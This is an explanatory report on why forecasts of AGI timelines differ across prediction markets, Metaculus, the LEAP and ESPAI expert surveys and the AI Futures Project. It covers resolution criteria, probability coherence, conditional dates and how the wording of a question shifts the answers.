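# Why AI forecasts disagree across markets, forecasting sites and expert surveys, and how to reconcile them

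## Where AI forecasts come from and how far apart they are

An AI forecast gives a date or a probability for a milestone, such as a machine passing a certain exam or doing every job that people do. The milestone that gets the most attention is AI that matches people in all areas. Most writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though each source defines the term differently.

Published forecasts for advanced AI are decades apart. In November 2026, a small team of specialists forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Six months earlier, a standing panel of AI experts had given 2050 as its middle estimate for AGI. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced estimates of 2047 for machines that do every task better than people and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about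 the future, and some comes from how each source turns opinions into a number.

### How each source gets its number

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The two biggest, Kalshi and Polymarket, use real money. On Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a YES share pays $1 if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The page displayed a 14% chance, so a share cost about 14 cents. Someone who thought the true chance was 25% would expect a share to pay 25 cents on average and would buy, pushing the price up. This is the argument for reading a price as a probability. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened, determine what that probability refers to.

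The displayed percentage is slightly approximate. Polymarket also runs a market on the value of the AI company Anthropic when it first sells shares to the public. In November 2026 that market, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, showed 65.5% for the range from $1.5 to $1.75 trillion. A YES share in that range cost 68.3 cents and a NO share cost 37.3 cents. Buying NO at 37.3 cents amounts to selling YES at 62.7 cents, so the displayed figure was the midpoint between the prices for selling and buying YES. Nobody could trade at that midpoint just then, and any probability within about three points of it was consistent with the prices on offer.

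Kalshi sells contracts on the same sort of announcement with several deadlines. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the Kalshi contracts in a cryptocurrency app, showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The longest contract requires only that OpenAI announce by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source used to settle it.

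Manifold works like these exchanges except that its users bet with play money. Anyone can open a market there and write its rules, so Manifold has several AGI markets with different wording. One of them copies its resolution criteria from Metaculus, the best-known forecasting site.

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading. The site publishes a combined forecast until the answer is known, then scores the users' probabilities. For a question about a date, the combined forecast is a central date with a range around it. About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single system must meet four conditions, including a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person) and one that involves handling physical objects.

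The other sources are surveys of selected people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a repeated survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panelists include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can tell whether the average forecast changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares panelists' ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters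 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

According to Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the research group AI Impacts put its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) to large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Each respondent gave a few probabilities or dates. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so the survey's headline date may not be one that any respondent gave. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the 2023 figures are not the most recent.

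Small specialist teams, by contrast, do a great deal of modelling. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", extrapolates measured trends and then adjusts the result by judgement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe their favourite method. They estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, subtract one, and find how long the remainder takes to double. They then extend the trend until the speed-up is large enough that a company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI coding tools. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, for example, the remainder is 0.5. If it doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after 18 months, which is a fivefold speed-up. The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the remainder doubles every twelve months instead, the same speed-up takes three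 years.

Three months later the team had changed its mind, as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had estimated how fast Anthropic was making progress, and from this the team inferred that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times. They then used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gave mid to late 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report for themselves gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure. The results are within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data behind them concerns a single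 company.

### Curves, medians, scores and odds

Most forecasts of when a milestone will be reached are a set of probabilities, one for each year. A cumulative curve shows the probability that the milestone has been reached by each date, so it never falls over time. In early 2025 the blog Forecasting AI Futures took such a curve from a series of Manifold markets, each on whether AGI would arrive before a given year. Traders put the chance at 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. The chance of arrival within a period is the difference between two of these figures, so the chance for 2026 through 2028 was 57 minus 14, or 43%.

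The median date is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In those Manifold prices, the curve rose from 47% to 57% during 2028, so it crossed 50% about three tenths of the way through the year, around April. The 25% and 75% dates are found the same way and show how sure the forecasters are. If the median is 2030 and the 75% date is 2060, forecasters see a one-in-four chance that the milestone comes after 2060.

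Manifold publishes both medians and averages, which can differ. If a forecaster thinks 2030, 2032 and 2060 are equally likely, the median is 2032 but the average is about 2041, because the one late date raises the average. AGI forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, so an average will tend to be later than a median drawn from the same beliefs.

The Brier score measures how accurate a forecast was once its deadline has passed. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Kalshi's 15% for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 will score 0.0225 (0.15 squared) if no announcement comes and 0.7225 (0.85 squared) if one does. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A forecast for 2047 can't be scored until the outcome is known, so the accuracy records of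 these sources rest on nearer milestones. Todd (2026) judged in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had expected those milestones too late.

The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by 1 − p, so a chance of 80% is odds of 4 and a chance of 20% is odds of 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which puts 80% at about +1.39, 50% at zero and 20% at −1.39. A one-point change in probability moves the log-odds much more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds only from 1 to 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them, from 49 to 99, and halves the chance of being wrong. Several methods for combining forecasts use log-odds for this reason.

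### The latest forecasts for human-level AI

The table below compares the sources. For ESPAI's 25% date, it uses the interpretation in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One Manifold figure comes from the technology news outlet The Information, and the other from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the market that copies the Metaculus rules.

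| Source | What has to happen | Date of answers | Respondents | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the human cost, and most panelists agree that it has | April–May 2026 | At least 264, counting superforecasters | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same | April–May 2026 | Counted above | – | 2047 | – |
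| Metaculus, general AI | One system meets four conditions, including a Turing test and a robotics task | June 2026 | 1,900 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Same | Between July and October 2026 | 1,900 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Same | After 10 November 2026 | 1,900 | – | April 2030 | – |
| Manifold, copy of the Metaculus question | Same | April 2026 | 23 | – | Average, not median: 2036 | – |
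| Manifold, AGI (The Information) | AGI arrives | Late 2025 | – | – | About 2036 | – |
| Kalshi (Solflare) | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | April 2026 | – | End of 2027 | After 2029 | – |
| ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | About 2032 | 2047 | – |
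| ESPAI, full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | October 2023 | 2,778 in the whole survey | – | 2116 | – |
| AI Futures Project, AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | November 2026 | 6 authors | – | During 2027 | – |
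| AI Futures Project, top experts (Lifland and colleagues) | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 6 authors | – | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |

The 50% dates run from 2027 to 2116. Without the ESPAI question on occupations, the latest is 2050, still more than twenty years after the earliest. The sources agree more closely on the early dates. Among those that publish a 25% date, the range is about 2028 to 2039, while the 75% dates run from 2036 to 2065. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AGI might take if it does not come soon.

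Three of the sources attach conditions that a bare date conceals. ESPAI told its respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. LEAP's dates apply only if most panelists come to agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A 50% chance by 2050 inside an 80% chance comes to roughly 40% overall, so the year in which the experts' unconditional chance reaches one half falls some way after 2050. (The arithmetic is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

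When people answered also matters. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was mid-2030 in early 2025, according to Forecasting AI Futures. By February 2026 it had moved to 2033, as 80,000 Hours reported, and it was still there in June. It then moved almost three years closer in under six months. The market figures for AGI all date from April 2026 or earlier, before that change, so comparing them with the November rows makes the markets look more sceptical of early AGI than their traders may now be.

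### What a gap between two forecasts can mean

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive sometimes differ because one group is more optimistic than another. LEAP, for example, asked its panelists when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as METR measures them. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. They all answered the same question within the same three weeks, so the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public reflects a real disagreement about one event. Further evidence can narrow a gap like that, and the benchmark results will eventually settle it.

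A Metaculus page copied between July and October 2026 gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. The questions describe different events, so the gap of more than three years need not reflect any disagreement. One forecaster could give both dates, expecting the easier event to come first. Averaging them would produce a date in early 2029 that answers neither question. Many rows in the table differ for the same reason, since a company's announcement, a robotics test and a vote of panelists are separate events that could happen in different years.

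A gap can also show that forecasts are incoherent, which means they break the rules of probability. One such rule is that if one event guarantees another, the first can't be more likely than the second. ESPAI's forecasts for its two milestones seem to break it. 80,000 Hours points out that an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should therefore be able to do every occupation too, so in every year the probability for occupations should be at least as high as for tasks. Instead it is much lower. The aggregate forecast reaches 10% by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, and it reaches 50% for occupations 69 years later than for tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people staying on in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought the questions through. If they did read "every occupation"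 as a harder test than "every task", the rule doesn't apply, and the problem is the wording of the questions.

Coherence applies to a single set of probabilities, held by one person or published as one aggregate, so two people who disagree break no rule. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. LEAP's experts give only a 25% chance that AI will meet LEAP's own condition by 2039, and that condition seems to require less skill, though it adds a price limit and a vote. Each group can be consistent, but a reader who copies both numbers into one list and treats them as a single view of the future can easily end up rating the harder achievement likelier than the easier one.

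It can be hard to tell from the numbers alone why two forecasts differ. In early 2025, the blog Forecasting AI Futures reported that Manifold traders gave a 14% chance of AGI arriving that year, while Kalshi stood at 24% and Polymarket at 27% for OpenAI announcing AGI that year. OpenAI can hardly have AGI unless AGI exists, but the higher figures can still be consistent with the lower one because the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts paid on an announcement. The blog's author thought OpenAI might well announce AGI as marketing, and an announcement without actual AGI would pay off on those two markets but not count on Manifold. The three-point gap between Kalshi and Polymarket needs another explanation, because both contracts appeared to cover the same announcement.

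## Deciding whether two forecasts describe the same event

In early 2025, Manifold priced AGI that year at 14% and Polymarket priced an OpenAI announcement of it at 27%, but one person could consistently hold both views. For example, someone might give a 12% chance that AGI arrives and OpenAI announces it, 2% that AGI arrives and OpenAI does not announce it, 15% that OpenAI announces an AGI that Manifold's rules would not accept, and 71% that none of these happens. That person gives AGI a 14% chance (12 + 2) and an announcement a 27% chance (12 + 15).

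Two forecasts conflict only when no single probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces both numbers. Many pairs that look far apart don't conflict in this sense, but accepting both numbers can still commit a reader to a further belief. Real AGI can account for at most 14 of the 27 percentage points on an announcement, so at least 13 must come from cases where AGI is announced but hasn't been achieved. Anyone who accepted both prices therefore had to think that an announcement, if it came, had at least about a 50% chance of being premature. A reader who finds that too cynical has a reason to doubt one of the prices, even though the two are consistent.

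### How two questions can be related

If one question is about event A and another is about event B, their relation depends on which combinations of answers are possible. P(A) is the probability of A.

| Relation | What can happen | What the probabilities must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Both or neither | P(A) = P(B) |
| A implies B | Both, B alone, or neither | P(A) can't exceed P(B) |
| Overlapping | Both, either one alone, or neither | Any P(A) and P(B) can coexist |
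| Unrelated | The same four, but one answer is no clue to the other | Any P(A) and P(B) can coexist, and the chance of both is P(A) × P(B) |

Deadlines are the simplest case of one event implying another. If OpenAI announces AGI before 2027, it has also done so before 2028 and before 2030, so Kalshi's prices for the three deadlines should rise with the date, as they did in April 2026. A NO on a narrower question doesn't imply a NO on a broader one. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that it was AGI. A YES would have settled any broader question about an OpenAI AGI announcement with a later deadline, but the question resolved NO, which left those questions open.

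For forecasts of dates, the rule applies to the whole cumulative curve. If a hard milestone can't arrive before an easy one, its curve can never be above the easy one's, so its 25%, 50% and 75% dates must each be the same or later. Comparing only the medians can miss a violation. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2032 for the easy milestone and 2035 for the hard one, which is the right order, but the 75% dates are 2060 and 2045. That forecaster gives the hard milestone a 75% chance of happening by 2045 and the easy one a smaller chance.

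When two events overlap, the probability of one doesn't limit the probability of the other, but the two probabilities do limit the chance that both happen. If A has a 70% chance and B has a 60% chance, the chance of both is at least 30%, because the two add up to 130%. The probabilities of events that can't both happen must add up to no more than 100%. Metaculus forecasters give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. These add up to 98%, so they are consistent even if no group could be both.

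AI milestones are almost always related because they depend on the same chips and research, so multiplying their probabilities to get the chance that all of them happen is usually a mistake. If two milestones each have a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and depend mostly on the same progress, the chance that both happen by then is much closer to 50% than to the 25% that multiplication gives.

### What each definition requires

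Metaculus' "weakly general" question requires one system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in an old chatbot contest
- a set of puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas)
- SAT mathematics, read from images of the exam pages, at the level of a student who beats three quarters of the others, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data
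- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system must learn from the screen and explore through all 24 rooms within a limited amount of play

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The question was still open some months later. Mollick's count does not account for two of the question's clauses. He combines three different models, while the question requires a single system. Whether GPT-4 passes on the SAT also depends on how many SAT papers OpenAI trained it on, which OpenAI has not published.

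The general AI question is open too. The system must pass a Turing test that allows images and audio and uses judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula 1 car from written instructions, solve 90% of interview-level coding problems on the first attempt, and do well on a large set of exam questions in many subjects.

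That exam clause has changed. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question requires at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average. The Metaculus page, as saved in March 2026 by Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, requires only the 90% average. Anything that meets the old clause meets the new one, so the current question must be at least as likely to resolve by any given date. The difference is probably small, because the robotics test looks like the harder obstacle. But Manifold's market is supposed to resolve by Metaculus's criteria, so if an AI averages 90% and scores below 75% in one subject, traders will have to argue about which text counts.

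The general AI question can also resolve without anyone running the tests. A confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could pass is enough, as is a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author picks.

80,000 Hours calls the definition of AGI in Metaculus's strong AGI question "not great". On Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would judge the system that resolves the question not to be AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence. But the complaint is reasonable, since every test is short and none involves a project that lasts for weeks. The definition is also oddly strict in one respect, because an AI that could do any office job would still fail if it couldn't build the model car.

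LEAP's definition of AGI covers only office work. The system must beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 at 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, and be on sale for no more than five times the human cost. In a footnote to the same post, the Forecasting Research Institute instead dates AGI to the first year in which a commercial system outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is harder to beat, but the footnote has no price limit, and an AI could do the vast majority of all tasks while failing at a whole occupation. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. The dates in this report use the first definition, which the institute gives beside the results.

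ESPAI's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers physical tasks as well as mental ones. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

| Milestone | Mental work | Physical work | Price limit | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
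| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics, an Atari game | None | None | One system meets all four conditions |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Harder Turing test, exam questions, coding problems | Assembling a model car | None | Demonstration, developers' statement or committee vote |
| AGI (LEAP) | 90% of tasks in every desk occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | None | Five times human cost | Most panelists agree |
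| HLMI (ESPAI) | Every task | Every task | Below human cost | It doesn't; respondents only estimate when |
| AGI announcement (Kalshi, Polymarket) | None | None | None | OpenAI makes the announcement |

The bottom row has no technical content, and an episode in September 2026 shows the difference this makes. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* said the post sounded more like marketing than measurement, although the research firm accepted that AGI of a sort was here. Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI, so his post didn't help anyone holding YES shares on an OpenAI announcement. If OpenAI's chief executive had posted the same words about the same model, those shares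 might well have paid out.

### Which milestone implies which

Very few of these implications hold strictly. The clearest one involves another market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Metaculus' general AI must pass such a test and do three other things, so the Turing test should come first or at the same time. This order must hold for averages as well as medians. But a copy of *AGI When?* showed an expected year of 2046, while Manifold's copy of the general AI question showed 2036 in April 2026. These forecasts contradict each other if the two Turing tests are equally hard and the prices come from about the same time. The second condition can't be confirmed because the copy of *AGI When?* is undated.

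As the questions are worded, general AI doesn't guarantee weakly general AI. The general AI question doesn't require a system to play *Montezuma's Revenge* or to have seen fewer than ten SAT papers, as the weak one does. A company could build a machine that passes all the harder tests but never qualifies for the easier question because its training data included too many SAT papers. The two events overlap heavily, but neither contains the other. Most forecasters presumably treat the weak version as a step towards general AI, and Metaculus' median for it is the earlier of the two.

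HLMI nearly implies LEAP's AGI, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would easily meet the 90% and price conditions. The exceptions are that "human workers" might mean ordinary workers rather than the top tenth, the machines might exist only in a laboratory, or the panelists might not agree. LEAP's AGI does not imply HLMI, because it need not do physical work and may cost five times as much as a person. On any normal reading, then, HLMI is the harder milestone and should come later.

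ESPAI's median forecast for HLMI was 2047, but LEAP's experts gave a later date, 2050, for the easier milestone. The 25% dates are further apart, at about 2032 for ESPAI and 2039 for LEAP. Differing definitions of AGI are the usual explanation for gaps between forecasts, but allowing for them here makes the gap bigger. Something else must explain it, such as who answered, the conditions attached to each date or the form of ESPAI's question.

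Metaculus' general AI and LEAP's AGI overlap, but neither implies the other. Metaculus requires a robot but doesn't test whether the system can do a job, while LEAP requires competence at every desk job but no robot. HLMI doesn't quite imply Metaculus' general AI either. Machines that beat people at every kind of work could assemble the car and answer the exam questions, but they might still fail the Turing test, because passing for human is a separate skill that a company may have no reason to build. Today's chatbots, for instance, reveal that they aren't human by refusing certain requests.

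The AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast for 2027 also overlaps with LEAP's AGI, but neither definition implies the other. A company might prefer AI researchers to the best human ones while AI was still poor at law. LEAP's AGI might beat 90th-percentile researchers at 90% of their tasks and still leave the company wanting its best human researchers for the other 10%. So a person could consistently accept both 2027 for the AI researcher and 2050 for LEAP's AGI. But this would be a strange view, because it requires believing either that AI takes more than two decades to go from outdoing the world's best AI researchers to handling ordinary office work, or that the panel takes a very long time to acknowledge it.

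### The condition inside LEAP's AGI date

In LEAP's forecast, the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that they eventually agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will agree before 2100.

To remove the condition, multiply the curve by 0.8:

| Year | If most panelists agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
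| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. A straight line between the curve's 50% date (2050) and its 75% date (2065) puts that in 2057. The true crossing is probably a little earlier because the curve is flattening, taking 11 years to climb from 25% to 50% and 15 years to climb from 50% to 75%. A smooth curve through the three points would reach 62.5% in about 2056. The same method moves the 25% date from 2039 to about 2042. An overall chance of 75% would need 93.75% on the conditional curve, which is somewhere after 2065, too far beyond the published dates to estimate precisely.

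Removing the condition adds about seven years to the commonly quoted LEAP date. It also widens the puzzle about HLMI, because LEAP's date for an easier milestone is now about ten years later than ESPAI's 2047. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the condition holds and a median year of 2047 if it does. That implies a 40% overall chance by 2047, so their 50% date is later, but it can't be interpolated without a 75% date.

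The two medians, 80% and 2050, may come from different experts, and how the experts' answers pair up can change the result a good deal. Suppose three experts give 95%, 80% and 40% for the panel ever agreeing, and 90%, 50% and 20% for agreement by 2050 if it ever agrees. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. If the answers pair up in the order listed, the experts' overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 85.5%, 40% and 8%, and the median is also 40%. But if the 95% expert says 20%, the 80% expert says 90% and the 40% expert says 50%, the overall chances are 19%, 72% and 20%, and the median is 20%. Another pairing gives a median of 47.5%, though the published medians are the same in all three cases.

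This matters more when experts disagree a lot, as LEAP's do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The experts who doubt that AGI will come this century most likely also expect it late if it comes, in which case 2057 is about right. The proper calculation would combine each panelist's two answers into an overall curve for that person, then take the median across panelists.

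Panelists are also forecasting the date of a vote, which could come later than the AI itself. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 and a decade of argument about whether it counts should answer 2055. The institute planned to run the panel through 2028, so the vote may never happen, and panelists have to imagine what people like themselves would say. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 exercise, also predicted a verdict, in their case whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The 2050 figure is about half of what LEAP's superforecasters imply for 2047, but a yes from Bostrom and a yes from most of a panel are different events, and LEAP's forecasts came after four more years of AI progress.

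### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

An earlier LEAP question caused trouble because the institute reported the answers as forecasts of a different event. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In November 2025, the institute published these as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

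Critics immediately objected, among other things, that the report had dropped the words "best match". A panelist who expects AI to stall completely still has to pick the slow scenario, because it is the nearest of the three, so 28% can't be the chance that the slow scenario comes true as written. This matters because even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute accepted the point about wording. A co-author of the report defended the scenarios, noting that some panelists had the opposite complaint and thought the slow scenario had already happened.

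The more serious objection was that the answers were predicted shares of the panel, not probabilities. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and one who is 99% sure should both answer 30%. Similarly, a candidate whom a model expects to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning the election.

How far off could the original reading be? Let q be the chance that AI progress really is rapid. Say a share a of the panel would choose "rapid" in that case, and a share b would choose it otherwise. The share to expect on average is then

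s = q × a + (1 − q) × b

and solving for the probability gives q = (s − b) / (a − b). The answer s equals q only if the panel would be unanimous, with a at 100% and b at zero. If a is 90% and b is 10%, an answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of about 16%. If a is 70% and b is zero, the same answer corresponds to about 33%.

Those figures assume that panelists report an average. Someone who reports the likeliest share could give a number much further from their probability of rapid progress. If a is 90% and b is 10%, a panelist who thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance would expect an average share of 42%, but the likeliest share is 10%, which is also a sensible answer to the question as LEAP worded it. The published percentages don't show whether panelists reported the average or the likeliest share.

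The institute asked in this odd way because no benchmark can settle whether progress up to 2030 was "rapid". Researchers who want to score forecasters and reward the good ones can instead ask them to predict what a group of informed people will say. The same author at first maintained that presenting the results as probabilities was fine once the report restored the "best match" wording. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its mind and corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

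LEAP's 2026 question about AGI also relies on the panel's opinion but avoids this problem, because it asks for the probability that the share passes 50%. The share either passes 50% or doesn't, so an answer of 80% means an 80% chance that it does.

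## How the form of a question changes the answer

Two surveys can ask about the same event and get different dates because one asks when it will happen and the other asks how likely it is by a certain year. This effect is usually hard to see because surveys also differ in who answered and when. To isolate it, researchers randomly split one group, give each half a different form of the question and compare the answers. If the halves are large, their opinions will be similar on average, so a big gap between their answers must come from the form of the question.

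### Asking for a date or for a probability

Every timing question in ESPAI comes in two forms. Half the respondents get the fixed-years form, which asks how likely an event is within 10, 20 or 40 years. The others get the fixed-probabilities form, which asks how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. Grace and colleagues kept each person on one form for the whole survey to minimise confusion.

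Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until the chance reaches 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance within the stated time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 5, 20, 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 40, 70, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2043. In the fixed-years half, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, in 2063. The team's fitted and averaged curves show the same doubling, reaching 50% at 17 years for the first half and 34 years for the second.

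The two halves also differ on full automation of labor (FAOL). One half gave a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. Interpolating linearly between those points gives about a 23% chance within 50 years, more than twice the 10% that the other half gave.

The effect also appears for nearer milestones, such as the automation of retail sales jobs. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median fixed-years respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents expected a 50% chance by that year or sooner. The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect is not limited to one sample.

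The cause of this gap is less clear. Part of it may be anchoring, the pull that a number in a question has on the answer. Someone with no settled view of 2043 might cautiously answer 30% when asked for the probability within 20 years, but "20 years" when asked when the probability will reach 50%. The answer scales also differ. Someone who thinks FAOL will never happen can write 0% in the fixed-years form, but has to invent a number of years in the other. Some people wrote enormous numbers, and the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, so the medians are the figures to use. These enormous answers don't explain the gap between the medians, though, because their exact size has little effect on a median.

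Question form matters for the puzzle of why LEAP's experts gave a later date (2050) for an easier milestone than ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI (2047). The 2047 figure pools both halves of ESPAI's sample. The half asked for years at fixed probabilities gave about 2040, and the half asked for probabilities at fixed years gave about 2057. LEAP's 25%, 50% and 75% dates suggest that its panelists also gave years for fixed probabilities. If so, the fair comparison is with 2040, and the gap grows from three years to ten. If they gave probabilities for fixed years instead, the comparison is with 2057 and the easier milestone has the earlier date, before any allowance for LEAP's condition that the panel eventually agrees.

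Contracts with deadlines, such as Kalshi's on an OpenAI announcement, are also fixed-years questions. ESPAI's respondents weren't betting, so it is unclear whether traders' prices lag in the same way.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's organisers also randomly gave some respondents the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 the second. The gap between their 50% dates has lasted through three surveys:

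| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL date is much less stable. It moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13. One likely reason is that the FAOL date is largely an extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, and their median at 50 years was only 10%. The year their curves reach 50% therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted. The type of curve they used always eventually reaches 100%, so even a respondent who thinks full automation is impossible contributes a date.

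The gap appears in the raw answers to both forms of the question, so it doesn't depend on extrapolation. The time to a 50% chance was 20 years against 70, and the chance within 20 years was 30% against 2%.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers really expected AI that does everything better than people, followed by several generations of little change. No respondent gave both forecasts, because different people were asked for the HLMI and FAOL dates. The gap between the dates therefore doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, but at least one of the two groups would probably have answered differently after considering both questions.

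Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap. They and others have suggested several explanations, which can be partly tested against the data.

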